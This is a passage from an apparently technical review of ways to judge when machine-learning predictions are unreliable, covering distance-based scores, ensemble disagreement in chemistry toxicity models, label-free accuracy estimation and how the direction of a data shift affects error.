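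They estimate the ratio from distances to examples whose labels they know. If u is the distance in the learned features to the k-th nearest example that the classifier got right, and v the distance to the k-th nearest that it got wrong, the score is

log v − log u

With u = 0.4 and v = 0.8, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the two distances are swapped, it is about −0.69. In practice, Heng and Soh average the logarithms over the k nearest examples of each kind.

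They tested two accurate image classifiers, CLIP and EVA, on mixtures of ordinary ImageNet photographs and altered or unusual images of the same classes. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, averaged over seven test sets for CLIP and four for EVA.

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| Distances to right and wrong examples | 5.9% | 4.3% |
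| Gap between the two highest class scores | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Gap combined with distances to right and wrong examples | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance was worse than confidence for both classifiers. Distances to right and wrong examples easily outperformed confidence but did not outperform the gap between the two highest class scores, which takes just as little compute. Adding these distances to the gap improved the result noticeably for CLIP and slightly for EVA. The method of Xia and Bouganis, designed for images of new classes, did worse than confidence in these tests, at 14.8% for CLIP and 5.9% for EVA.

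The improvement is not clear evidence that distance from the training set adds information, because the new score uses knowledge of where the classifier has made mistakes, as the smoothed error bound of Ji and colleagues does. For CLIP, the reference examples came from ImageNet, not from the web images CLIP was trained on. The score therefore measures whether an image resembles those CLIP classified correctly or those it misclassified, and an image can be close to the misclassified ones without being far from CLIP's training data.

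### Toxicity and melting points

In chemistry, the main alternative to distance is ensemble disagreement. Tetko, Sushko and colleagues (2008), in *Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis*, compared the two on twelve models that predict how toxic a molecule is to a single-celled freshwater organism. The models learned from 644 molecules, and the researchers tested them on 449 others. They compared six kinds of what they call "distance to model":

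- the average Euclidean distance to the nearest training molecules
- Tanimoto distance
- leverage, which measures how unusual a molecule's descriptors are given their spread in the training set
- the error when a simplified statistical model reconstructs the descriptors
- how differently an ensemble's members respond to a molecule and to the training molecule with the most similar pattern of predictions
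- the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions

To compare the measures, Tetko and colleagues sorted the molecules by each one, divided them into groups and estimated the spread of the errors in each group. They then calculated how much better these separate spreads described the errors than a single spread for all the molecules did.

Ensemble disagreement, the standard deviation of predictions across the different groups' models, was the best measure for eleven of the twelve models on the test molecules. For a simple linear model, it separated molecules with an error spread of 0.36 from others with a spread of 1.2, on a scale where 1 is a factor of ten in concentration. Leverage separated the molecules less well, into sets with spreads of 0.50 and 0.66.

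The same disagreement score worked for models with very different descriptors and methods, so the models tended to fail on the same molecules. Tetko and colleagues conclude that the error depends on a molecule's similarity to the training set and not on the choice of model. But some molecules may also be harder to measure. In repeated laboratory tests, results varied almost twice as much for chemically reactive molecules as for those with a simpler toxic effect. Disagreement between models could partly reflect how much the measurements vary.

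*Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2019) reports that, in predicting melting points, disagreement among the models in an ensemble rose as molecules became less similar to the training set, but fell again for those with almost no similarity to it. Disagreement was therefore misleadingly low where a warning was most needed, and it failed to identify the large errors. A score based on similarity to all the training molecules did identify them.

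One possible reason, at least for ensembles of decision trees, is that the trees split mostly on whether a molecule contains certain fragments. A molecule with none of these fragments takes the "no" branch at each of these splits, so all the trees may give it much the same prediction.

The study repeated the comparison on four other molecular datasets, using random forests. Similarity was significantly better at identifying unreliable predictions for molecules outside the applicability domain, while disagreement was slightly but consistently better for molecules inside it. This may explain why Tetko and colleagues obtained such good results with disagreement. Their training and test molecules came from the same laboratory's testing programme, so few of the test molecules may have been completely unlike the training set.

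### Estimating accuracy without labels

Measuring a model's accuracy on a new set of inputs, such as the images from a hospital that has just installed it, can be expensive because many of the inputs must be labelled. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, try instead to estimate accuracy from the difference between the new set and the training set.

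One measure of this difference is the Fréchet distance. It summarises the learned features of each set by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then computes

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the training features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new features have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the Fréchet distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

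Turning the distance into an estimate of accuracy requires examples of how the two are related:

1. Transform a labelled set of images in many ways, for example by rotating them, to create many new sets with known labels.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on each set and the set's Fréchet distance from the training data.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from distance.
4. Apply it to the distance of the unlabelled set.

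The estimate is reliable only if real changes affect the classifier the same way the artificial ones do. Two sets can also have the same Fréchet distance for very different reasons. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) therefore gives the regression a more detailed description of each set's features.

A simpler way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data is to measure how much its average confidence changes between a familiar dataset and the new one. Guillory and colleagues found in 2021 that this change predicted accuracy better than distances between the distributions did. Suppose a classifier has 92% accuracy and 95% average confidence on familiar images. If its average confidence falls to 85% on new images, the simplest version of the method subtracts the ten-point fall from the 92% accuracy and estimates an accuracy of 82%.

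A later method by Garg and colleagues (2022) uses a confidence threshold instead of the average. It sets the threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the known accuracy, 92% in this example. If 78% of the new images are above the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on them is 78%.

Error can also be estimated from how often networks disagree on unlabelled data, according to earlier work cited in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021). If two networks trained in the same way give different answers for 18% of new images, the estimated error is 18%. The estimate will be too low if both networks often make the same mistake.

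Accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence fail when accuracy drops but confidence barely changes. Qwen's accuracy was 68.0% on the nearest functions, and its average confidence was three points lower on the farthest functions than on the nearest. Subtracting those three points would give an estimated accuracy of about 65% on the farthest functions, but the actual accuracy was 53.9%.

### Equal distances and unequal errors

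A distance between datasets measures how far the inputs have moved, but the effect on accuracy also depends on the direction of the move. Suppose a classifier has two learned features and uses only the first, predicting A when it is negative and B when it is positive. In the training data, the first feature averages −2 for class A and 2 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. If the classes are equally common and the feature is normally distributed within each, the classifier is wrong 2.3% of the time.

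Adding 3 to every image's second feature gives one new test set, and adding 3 to every image's first feature gives another. Both are at a Fréchet distance of 9 from the training data. The change in the second feature doesn't affect the model's answers, so the error stays at 2.3%. The change in the first feature moves the average for class A from −2 to 1, across the boundary, and the error rises to 42%.

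The direction of the shift may also explain why the network of Ievtushenko and colleagues did worse on functions from unfamiliar projects than on functions with later security flaws, which were further from the training data. On average, the repaired functions from unfamiliar projects were closer to the centre of the flawed training functions than to the centre of the repaired ones, which was not true of any other test group. The network wrongly flagged 50.7% of these repaired functions as flawed.

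The correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a model predicts from a house's size and location whether it will sell for more than €300,000. If all prices rise by 20%, houses that would have sold for between €250,000 and €300,000 now belong in the other class. If these make up 10% of the houses, the model's error could rise by as much as ten percentage points. Because the inputs are the same, the distances from the training set, the model's confidence and the agreement within an ensemble don't change, and the error can be detected only with new sale prices.
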